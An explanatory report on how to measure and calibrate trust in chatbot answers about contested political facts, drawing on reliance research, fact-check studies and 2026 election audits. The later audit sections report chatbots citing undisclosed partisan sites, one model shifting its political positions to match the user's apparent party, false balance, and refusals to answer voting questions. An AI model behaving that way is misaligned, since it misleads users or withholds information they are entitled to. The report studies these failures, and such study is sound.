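# Calibrating user trust in AI answers on contested political facts

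## What appropriate trust in an AI answer means and how it is measured

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether things they have heard about politics are true. The answers are often right and sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Calibrating trust means getting people to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, so that they learn from the chatbot without picking up its errors. Engineers and psychologists were working on this problem with autopilots and diagnostic software long before chatbots existed. Politics complicates it because users usually already favor a side, and the sides may disagree about what the right answer is.

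Suppose a user asks an AI whether immigration takes jobs from American citizens. The question concerns a contested political fact, meaning a factual claim that partisans dispute, whether or not the evidence settles it. In June 2026, the polling company Gallup (2026) asked 2,043 American adults how legal immigration affects job opportunities for US-born workers, and 58% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats saw a negative effect. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reports that 33% of the whole sample saw a negative effect and 27% a positive one.

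### One question, three kinds of dispute

Part of the user's question has an answer. A panel of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, reviewed twenty years of research and found little evidence that immigration significantly affects the overall employment of native-born workers. The National Academies' *New Report Assesses the Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2016) also lists exceptions. Immigration reduces the hours that native-born teenagers work, though not the number who have jobs, and there is some evidence that new immigrants reduce the employment of earlier ones. The panel included George Borjas, the economist best known for arguing that immigration lowers native wages, so the finding is hard to dismiss as one side's view.

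Later research supports the same conclusion or a stronger one. Caiumi and Peri (2025), in *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux*, estimated that each 1% rise in immigrant employment goes with a small increase in the share of natives who work, of about 0.04 to 0.065 percentage points. Chloe East and Elizabeth Cox studied what happens when immigrants leave, comparing regions that had a sudden surge in immigration arrests in 2025 with regions that had none (CU Boulder, *Heightened ICE enforcement harms US-born workers, shrinks workforce*, 2026). US-born workers gained no jobs where arrests surged, and 1.3% fewer US-born men with a high school education or less were working there. This is only supporting evidence, because a wave of arrests is not simply the reverse of gradual immigration, and regions with surges may differ from the rest in other ways.

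A good answer to this part of the question gives a firm verdict. A verdict is the label an AI gives a claim (true, false, unverifiable), and here it is roughly "false for citizens' employment overall, with small exceptions". The answer avoids false balance, which means giving a poorly supported view the same weight as a well supported one. It should also define "take jobs". A roofer may well lose a job to a newcomer in a year when citizens' total employment does not fall, and a user who knows that roofer will think the chatbot is lying unless the answer distinguishes individual job losses from total employment.

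The good user response is to move toward the answer, from whichever side. For a Republican who expected job losses, the answer is incongruent: it does not fit the user's own political side. For many Democrats it is congruent, and their test is whether they also take in the part about teenagers and earlier immigrants. (The same two words apply to a chatbot that users see as leaning toward or away from their side.)

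The evidence is open on a slightly different question, whether immigration lowers the pay of the least educated citizens. The National Academies panel concluded that any wage losses fall mostly on earlier immigrants and on natives who did not finish high school. The economist Jennifer Hunt describes something of a consensus that effects on the average native worker are small or zero, but less agreement about less-skilled workers. Caiumi and Peri calculate that immigration between 2000 and 2023 *raised* the wages of natives with a high school degree or less by 2.6% to 3.4%. *Does Immigration Affect Native Wages?* (Nedoncelle, Marchal and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 2,992 estimates from 88 studies, found an average wage effect near zero with a wide spread, much of which came from differences in method. Studies that compare regions tend to give more positive results than studies that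 compare skill groups nationally, and studies that combine the two give more negative ones.

On the wage question, a chatbot should give the range, explain in a sentence why competent economists reach different conclusions, and not give a verdict. Two devices can convey this. An uncertainty display is any wording, number, label or highlighting that shows users how sure the AI is. A disagreement signal is anything that shows users that models, sources or viewpoints differ on the answer. Users who were certain in either direction should come away less certain. They should not conclude that everything about immigration and work is unsettled, since the employment finding stands whether or not the wage question is resolved.

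The third dispute is over how to weigh the facts, and it arises in questions that sound factual and partly are, such as "is immigration bad for American workers?" The National Academies panel also found that immigrant labour makes child care, house cleaning and home repair cheaper, but no dataset can establish how many cheaper repairs make up for a teenager's lost hours, or whether the immigrant's own wages should count. A good answer reports the facts and identifies the judgement that remains, and a good user updates on the facts but makes that judgement themselves. *Overreliance* and *underreliance*, the standard names for the two errors users make, don't apply to this judgement, because both presuppose a right answer. AI advice can still influence it, however. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that moral advice may have no single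 correct answer, and cites earlier work in which AI advice swayed moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent.

Sorting a question into one of these three classes is itself part of the political argument, and people can abuse it. A partisan who dislikes the employment finding can call it "a matter of opinion". A cautious chatbot can have the same effect by treating a settled question as open, and a user who follows its answer ends up less accurate than one who ignores it.

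### Trust, reliance and two ratios

Trust is what a person says or feels about how believable an answer or a system is. Reliance is what a person does with an answer, especially whether they change their own judgement to match it. A person can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but think a particular tip is a mistake.

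Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when both errors are rare. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state a stricter ideal, that people should follow an AI recommendation if and only if it is correct, but they add that people in experiments often cannot do this.

To detect either error, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Most experiments therefore borrow a design from older work on human advisers, in which people judge a claim, see the advice, and then judge the claim again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used this design. When a claim is either true or false, there are eight possible outcomes, because the first judgment, the advice, and the final judgment can each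 be right or wrong.

| First judgement | AI answer | Final judgement | Scoring by AI answer and final judgement | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct switch |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct hold |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |
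| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues throw out the four rows in which the AI merely agreed with the person's first judgement. If a Democrat thinks a claim is false, and the chatbot answers "false", and the Democrat still thinks it is false, nobody can tell whether the chatbot had any influence. From the remaining four rows they build two ratios:

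- **Relative AI reliance**: among cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switches.
- **Relative self-reliance**: among cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user holds firm.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Someone who copies every chatbot answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who ignores the chatbot scores the reverse.

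Imagine a user who judges 100 political claims and gets 60 right unaided, with a chatbot that gets 80 right. In 30 cases the user is wrong and the chatbot right, and the user switches in 12, for a relative AI reliance of 40%. In 10 cases the user is right and the chatbot wrong, and the user holds firm in 7, for a relative self-reliance of 70%. If agreement leaves everything else in place, the user gains 12 right judgements, loses 3, and finishes with 69. That is better than 60 and worse than the 80 that blind copying would have produced. (Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a person and AI who together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. By that standard this user fails, and so did the participants in their own experiment.)

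The discarded rows are worth re-examining for political questions. On a true-or-false claim, two of them describe a person who held a view, learned that the AI shared it, and then dropped it. On most subjects that is noise, but a user who regards the chatbot as belonging to the other party could take its agreement as a sign that they had missed something. Reporting only the two ratios would hide this reaction.

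### What a rational user could do

The imaginary user would have done better by copying every answer, but would then have violated the if-and-only-if ideal by accepting all 20 wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition on this ground, since it counts errors against people who had no means of detecting them. They propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and distinguishing between following the AI too much or too little overall and following it on the wrong occasions.

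In the example, the user and chatbot disagree in 40 cases. If the claims and answers contain enough clues to tell every time which of the two is right, an ideal reader would finish with 90 right judgements. The actual user sided with the chatbot in 15 of the 40 cases and finished with 69. An ideal reader limited to siding with the chatbot 15 times would do so only when it was right, and finish with 75. So of the 21 points between 90 and 69, the user lost 15 by siding with the chatbot too seldom and 6 by choosing the wrong cases. Telling the user about the chatbot's track record might fix the larger loss, while the smaller one calls for help in spotting errors or a reason to look harder. If the material contained no clues, the best anyone could do would be to copy all the chatbot's answers, including the wrong ones, and finish with 80.

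Belief comes in degrees, though, so an answer can move a user from "probably false" to "could be true" without the user accepting it. The standard for such changes is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence, given what they thought before and how reliable the evidence is.

Suppose a user gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, and the AI labels 90% of true claims and 15% of false claims "true". Of 100 claims that seem equally likely to the user, 40 are true and 60 are false. The AI labels 36 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones "true". Since 36 of those 45 claims are true, a "true" label should raise the user's estimate from 40% to 80%. The AI labels the other 55 claims "false", and only 4 of them are true, so a "false" label should lower the estimate to about 7%.

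An answer of "true" from a worse AI is much weaker evidence. If the AI labels 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones "true", then 24 true claims and 24 false ones get the label, and the user's confidence should rise only from 40% to 50%. A shortcut is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two rates, which is 90/15 = 6 for the first AI and 60/40 = 1.5 for the second. Odds of 2 to 3 then become 4 to 1 with the first AI and even with the second.

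Rational people can get the same good answer and still disagree. After the better AI says "true", a user who starts at 10% should move to 40%, and a user who starts at 80% should move to 96%. They are still 56 points apart, though both have updated correctly. The benchmark tests how far each person moved, so a study that measures only whether the partisan gap closed uses a standard that rationality does not require people to meet.

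The other concerns suspicion of bias. Suppose a conservative believes that the chatbot endorses 90% of true claims that favour the left and 60% of false ones. Then an answer of "true" should multiply their odds on such a claim by only 1.5, so a small change in their view of the claim is the correct response given that belief. If the belief is mistaken, the user is reasoning correctly from a wrong view of the chatbot, and lecturing them about open-mindedness will not help.

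Ordinary users don't know these rates, which vary with the subject and the model and have to be established by audits. A chatbot can state its confidence as a substitute, but this is useful only to the extent that the model is calibrated. Model calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. A well calibrated model is right on nine out of ten of the answers it gives at "90% sure". Calibration is a property of the model, so users can still ignore accurate confidence figures or believe inaccurate ones.

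### Why lower trust is not better calibrated trust

Chatbots make mistakes, but a drop in trust does not always mean that people are judging their answers better. Discernment is the gap between how far people believe true claims and how far they believe false ones. For AI answers, it is the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a discernment of 20 percentage points. If a warning label lowers those figures to 70% and 50%, discernment is still 20 points. The label has produced blanket dismissal, which is lower acceptance of AI answers whether they are right or wrong. If the label instead lowers the figures to 78% and 40%, discernment rises to 38 points.

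If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, then for every 100 answers the blanket warning leads the user to reject 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. The discerning change leads the user to reject fewer than 2 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. The blanket warning would help if the chatbot were right only 20% of the time, because the user would then reject 8 more wrong answers and only 2 more right ones. Whether distrust is sensible therefore depends on the chatbot's error rate, but even when it is sensible, the user has become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a person who accepts a random 80% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time has, in a sense, matched their trust to its accuracy, but has shown no discernment.

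Psychologists have a more refined tool for this in signal detection theory, which estimates separately how well a person tells two classes of things apart (written d′) and how readily they answer "true" at all (written c). Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, used it on news headlines. Applied to the figures above, d′ goes from 0.59 to 0.52 after the blanket warning and to 1.03 after the discerning change. The readiness to accept shifts by almost exactly the same amount both times, from −0.55 to −0.26. A survey that asked only how willing people were to believe the chatbot could hardly tell the two apart. (The small fall in d′ after the blanket warning, where the simple gap does not move, comes from the formula, and is a reason not to make much of small differences between studies that use different measures.)

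Partisanship seems to affect people's readiness to believe news more than their ability to tell true from false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of headlines, political and otherwise, in most cases without any AI. People told true from false news well, with a gap of 1.12 standard deviations between their ratings of the two. They erred towards doubt, recognising false news as false more reliably than true news as true. When headlines favoured the other political side, doubt rose by a large 0.78 standard deviations while discernment hardly changed. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news. If something similar holds for chatbots, interventions that only add suspicion address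 the wrong problem. But it may not hold, because people come to a chatbot with a question, unlike when they read a headline.

### Why measurement is hard

All of these measures need an answer key that records which claims are true, and for contested claims somebody has to write it. Dobbs and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and their true ones from mainstream outlets including CNN, NPR and Fox News. This is about as good as the usual practice gets, but the resulting set was still lopsided. Of 70 false headlines, 54 favoured Republicans and 16 favoured Democrats. Of 70 true ones, 31 favoured Republicans and 39 favoured Democrats.

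A Democrat and a Republican who know nothing and endorse whatever flatters their party would get opposite scores on that set. The Democrat would accept 56% of the true items and 23% of the false ones, for a discernment of plus 33 points. The Republican would accept 44% and 77%, for minus 33. To address this problem, Dobbs and colleagues repeated their analyses on 64 headlines with equal numbers in every combination of party and truth, where both partisans would score zero. But if one party's politicians currently spread more falsehoods, a balanced set misrepresents what people meet in daily life. Neither kind of set is neutral, so researchers should report which one they used.

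The key also restricts what researchers can study. Nearly all claims that fact-checkers rated false, or that come from sober news reports, concern settled questions. Researchers who build an experiment from these claims cannot learn how people handle answers about low-skilled wages, where the right response is to stay unsure. Keys also go out of date, so anyone who scores answers about immigration and jobs needs to decide whether to use the research of 2016 or of 2026 as the standard.

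Survey answers may not show what people believe. Some may be partisan cheerleading, which means giving an answer that makes one's party look good without believing it. For a study reported in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two photographs just after Donald Trump's first inauguration, one of his crowd and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% picked the photograph of Trump's crowd, though they could probably see that it was smaller. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered people small sums for correct answers to factual questions, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. When they also paid for "don't know", it shrank by about four fifths.

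Researchers disagree about how much cheerleading goes on. Adam Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, tried several ways of getting people to drop insincere answers about political rumours and found that few did. Cheerleading probably varies by question and is worst where the answer is obvious and the question is highly symbolic. It makes both outcomes in AI experiments harder to interpret. A Republican who sticks to "true" after a chatbot answers "false" may have changed their mind but chosen not to show it. Paying for correct answers is an imperfect fix, because people who want the money will give whatever answer they think the researcher counts as correct, and the AI answer on the screen is the obvious guess.

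Many studies measure trust with questionnaires, which are cheaper than the methods above but a poor proxy for appropriate trust. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was wrong, by design, half the time. One group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. That group switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 39% of the cases where they could, against 30% for the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The two groups kept a right answer against wrong advice about equally often (69% and 72%). Their trust in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was also nearly the same (4.40 and 4.45), so a researcher with only the questionnaire would have found no effect. Hotel reviews don't involve party loyalty as political questions can, but if anything that makes the questionnaire's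 failure to detect the difference more worrying.

In a more recent study of AI advice that came with explanations and evidence, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the advice, which means the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence gave lower ratings, while those who relied more on the AI's explanations gave higher ones. Raees and Papangelis reach the same conclusion about self-reported trust from their review of 22 studies, since a person can report high trust in a system that agrees with them without showing that they would notice if it were wrong. The tasks in those studies came mostly from education, business and leisure, and 20 of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, so the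 same problem can be expected in politics, but these studies don't establish it.

Behavioural measures also need careful interpretation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. They also made people follow advice somewhat more, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an adviser is right more often than wrong, deferring to it a little more raises the share of appropriate decisions even if people are no better at judging its advice. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) raises a further difficulty, which is that researchers cannot tell from a final answer whether a person checked the reasoning and agreed or just clicked through.

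Participants may also change their ratings to please the experimenter, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who rates a claim, reads an AI answer and then rates the claim again can guess what the experimenter hopes to see. The best evidence on how serious this problem is comes from a 2019 paper by Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. Results barely changed, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not reliably produce demand effects. This is reassuring, though none of the five experiments asked people to judge one claim twice with advice in between, a design whose purpose is especially easy to guess. Measuring again some weeks later helps, as does a comparison group that discusses an unrelated topic with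 the same chatbot.

The before-and-after design may also understate how much people rely on AI answers outside the laboratory. It makes participants commit to a view before they see the answer, and people dislike reversing themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot at home may have no view yet, and so nothing to reverse.

### What people did with human fact-checks

Long before chatbots, political scientists measured what happened when journalists told partisans that they had their facts wrong. In the most famous study, *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and some then read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more convinced that the weapons had existed than conservatives who did not. This became known as the backfire effect, and for some years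 people widely believed that corrections only strengthen false beliefs. The paper's findings were more limited, since a follow-up experiment with different wording did not reproduce the effect among conservatives as a whole.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where the backfire effect ought to appear, and found no case of it. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and argued that unreliable measures, often a single survey question, may account for some of the reported cases. Backfire may still occur occasionally, for some people on some subjects, but it has not held up as a general account of how partisans treat unwelcome facts.

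People on both sides move toward the correction, by differing amounts. *Fact-Checking: A Meta-Analysis of What Works and for Whom* (Walter and colleagues, 2020) covered 30 studies of political fact-checks and found a modest average effect on beliefs of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was considerably weakened by existing beliefs, ideology, corrections that refuted only part of a claim, and "truth scales", the graded meters that fact-checking sites often print. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

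People can accept a factual correction without changing their political opinions. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) corrected claims that Trump had made in 2016 about crime and unemployment. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change. A chatbot has not failed if its answers have the same effect, since a user who learns that immigration has not reduced citizens' employment can still want less immigration.

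Nearly all the corrections in these experiments were accurate. The experiments therefore measure how often people accept a right answer, but provide almost no evidence of how often the same people would accept a wrong one delivered in the same format and the same confident tone. Gullible and discerning readers respond the same way to a sound fact-check, so distinguishing them requires showing them mistaken ones.

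## Audits of how often AI answers on political facts are right

To judge how much a chatbot's "true" or "false" should change their minds, users need to know how often it gives each answer to true claims and to false ones. Auditors try to measure this by asking several chatbots a set of questions and grading the replies. Their published failure rates range from 0% to 90%, and much of the variation comes from differences in questions and grading. Only some audits covered contested political facts. Much of the work from 2026 is about how and when to vote, which partisans seldom dispute, but it provides the clearest evidence of where the models go wrong.

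### Rating claims as a fact-checker would

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 contested claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "true" through "half true" to "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that they had too little information. An answer counted as right only if it matched PolitiFact's rating exactly.

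Without search or other help, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of claims, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, on 42%. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the claims "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have beaten most of the models. Models that reason at length before answering did little better than ordinary ones. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal and Google's not at all. A version of GPT-4o with search reached 77%, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 32% to 29% with search on and rarely showed a link.

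DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the six summaries closest to the claim. GPT-4o's score rose from 27% to 86%, and the score of the version with search rose from 77% to 92%. They conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six 98% of the time. A model could do very well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. The search result has a similar weakness, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 46% of its answers. Both high scores are therefore for claims that a fact-checker has already checked. Accuracy could be much lower on new claims that no one has checked yet.

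Six-way scoring makes the models look worse than a user would find them. A model that answers "false" where PolitiFact chose "pants on fire" gets no credit, though the user learns from either rating that the claim is untrue. In the best set-up, about 60% of the mistakes were on "pants on fire" claims, most of which the model had called "false". When researchers in earlier work cited by DeVerna and colleagues merged the ratings into true and false, the much older GPT-3 got nearly 70% right.

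Letting models decline to rate a claim for lack of information helped little, because they often rated claims even when the database search had failed to find the relevant summary. Users therefore could not rely on a model to withhold its verdict when evidence was missing.

### Voter questions before the 2026 midterms

Several organisations audited chatbots ahead of the November 2026 American elections. A unit of the consultancy Dewey Square Group collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using prompts worded from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Interim results appeared in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (IFPG and Gardner, 2026). For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD),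 which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models 200 questions about ten states in June. They asked in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 responses. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google search.

Other audits covered news more broadly. Forum AI, which has experts judge AI answers, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists know the news well but have a stake in the result, because the assistants compete with their employers for readers.

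| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | registration and election dates, six states | any checkable claim wrong | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | wider set of common questions, three states | any checkable claim wrong | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | voting procedures, ten states | outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
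| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | the same | outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | the same | outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | voting logistics, October 2026 | outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | the same | could mislead a voter, e.g. into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
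| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | elections | at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | elections | fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| EBU and BBC | news | major problem of accuracy | 20% |
| EBU and BBC | news | any significant problem | 45% |

The scoring rule alone can more than double an error rate. ISD's figure rises from 12% to 29% when incomplete answers count as errors, and Forum AI's rises from 36% to 90% when bias and sourcing problems do. Narrower definitions of error are the useful ones for calibrating trust, because an answer that omits provisional ballots may keep someone from voting but contains no false statement for the user to reject.

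The choice of questions matters as much. In its later round, States United asked common questions, such as when the general election is, in three states. ISD picked its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in court. In Arizona, for instance, voters whose signatures don't match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem, instead of the five business days they had under the older rule. Every model except Gemini gave the older deadline. Wording has an effect too. Utah asks for four identifying digits on a mail ballot but will still count a ballot without them if the signature checks out. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When it asked broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 responses mentioned the digits, and 4 of those explained that a ballot without them could still count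 if the signature checked out.

Chatbots differ so much in accuracy that an average is misleading. In the IFPG data, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. A user who had learned that "AI" gets 13.9% of these questions wrong would trust Claude too much and ChatGPT slightly too little. The ranking is fairly similar in other audits. In ISD's English results, the share of accurate and complete answers was 89% for GPT-5.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 66% for Grok 4.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's accuracy scores as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Three groups using different questions and graders all found ChatGPT well ahead of Claude, and their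 agreement is better evidence than any single percentage.

NPR reported the IFPG results together with its own test, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of these findings, Microsoft and Meta gave general statements, and SpaceX, which owns Grok, did not respond.

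It is only partly clear why some models do better. Government sites supplied 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ISD's procedural questions and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these two models were the most accurate, so the mix of sources can't fully explain accuracy. Whether a model looks anything up seems to matter more, since only a third of the responses without citations were complete. The results by state suggest two separate causes of error. In Arizona, no model passed 70% and the gap between best and worst was small, probably because good, current pages were hard for any model to find. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available but some models failed to use it.

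Every model gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete responses fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish responses left out conditions and exceptions. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", the shares were 77% in English and 42% in Spanish. The IFPG researchers found that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

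### Claims that partisans dispute

Models did better on politically charged questions than on procedural ones. For each state, ISD also wrote five leading questions based on false or misleading claims about topics such as noncitizen voting, rigged voting machines and stuffed drop boxes. The six models refuted the claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. In most of the other responses the models hedged, Muse Spark and Gemini most often. A language model graded the responses, and analysts who checked a 5% sample put its accuracy between 92% and 100%.

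De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the high rate to the many fact-checks and news stories about past fraud claims that the models can draw on. The exceptions fit this explanation. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, which is vaguer and harder for journalists to debunk. If the explanation is right, a chatbot deserves a good deal of trust when asked about a well-known false claim, but much less when asked about a new rumour about a county clerk.

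In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false foreign narratives about three-quarters of the time. That would be a poor score for an encyclopedia, but a user without a chatbot would usually use a search engine, and one expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did this well with ordinary search "would be ecstatic".

Tests from 2024 suggest that the models have improved on such questions. Election officials and other experts who graded chatbots for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Claude showed false balance when it called the allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", though several official reviews had upheld the result. During that year's British election, according to Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions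 and fact-checks*, ChatGPT-4o answered correctly 78% of the time and Gemini often declined to answer. The size of any improvement is uncertain because the questions and graders changed from one test to the next.

Recent audits test how rarely chatbots endorse false claims, but they leave a serious gap in what we know about how often chatbots endorse true ones. ISD's leading questions and NPR's test both used false or misleading claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would have scored 100% on either. Such a chatbot would make its users worse informed, especially since people already tend to doubt true news. DeVerna and colleagues did include true claims, but PolitiFact had rated only about 10% of their set plainly "true".

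### Partisan sites cited as local news

An accurate answer can still rest on a source that the user would discount if they knew who ran it. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit in Politico Magazine of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard wrote that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). NewsGuard has a financial interest in finding this problem because it sells the sort of label that would fix it.

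NPR independently found the same thing, though mainly in ChatGPT. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT picked up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) gives an example. Asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. His plan may really have been the most detailed, in which case an auditor who checked only the facts would have marked the answer correct.

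ISD, by contrast, found that no model was inclined to cite partisan sources. Its questions about procedure led mostly to government sites, whereas questions about candidates lead to outlets that cover them. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner also found that sources depended on the question. Partisan outlets were cited more when researchers repeated attacks on Democratic candidates (they did not test attacks on Republicans). Even then, such outlets made up only 8.3% of citations, but this is closer to NewsGuard's 48.2% than it looks, because answers in the IFPG data carried about ten citations each. If 8.3% of links were partisan and fell at random, nearly 60% of answers would contain at least one.

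Reputable sources can also lean politically. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited sites with high reliability ratings and left-leaning Twitter audiences, even after they excluded PolitiFact. The measure of lean reflects who shares a site, not whether its articles are slanted, but a conservative user who scans the links will probably notice the lean without realising that the sites are reliable. The sources users see also depend on the model. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced answers about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok favoured the *New York Times* while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

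A link may not support the sentence it accompanies. States United cites a study commissioned by the *New York Times* in which Google's AI summaries linked to sources that did not back their statements in 37% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The questions were general, not political.

### Answers that change with the user

Nearly all of these auditors used accounts with no history, so their error rates apply to users about whom the chatbot has no information. Real users reveal their politics through how they phrase questions and what they have asked before. During the 2024 American campaign, researchers found that a model answered the same question about health care politics differently depending on whether the prompt hinted that the user was a Democrat or a Republican. The facts were often accurate in both cases, but the positions changed. This is not as bad as telling each side conflicting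 facts, but a model can also mislead by selecting which true facts to present.

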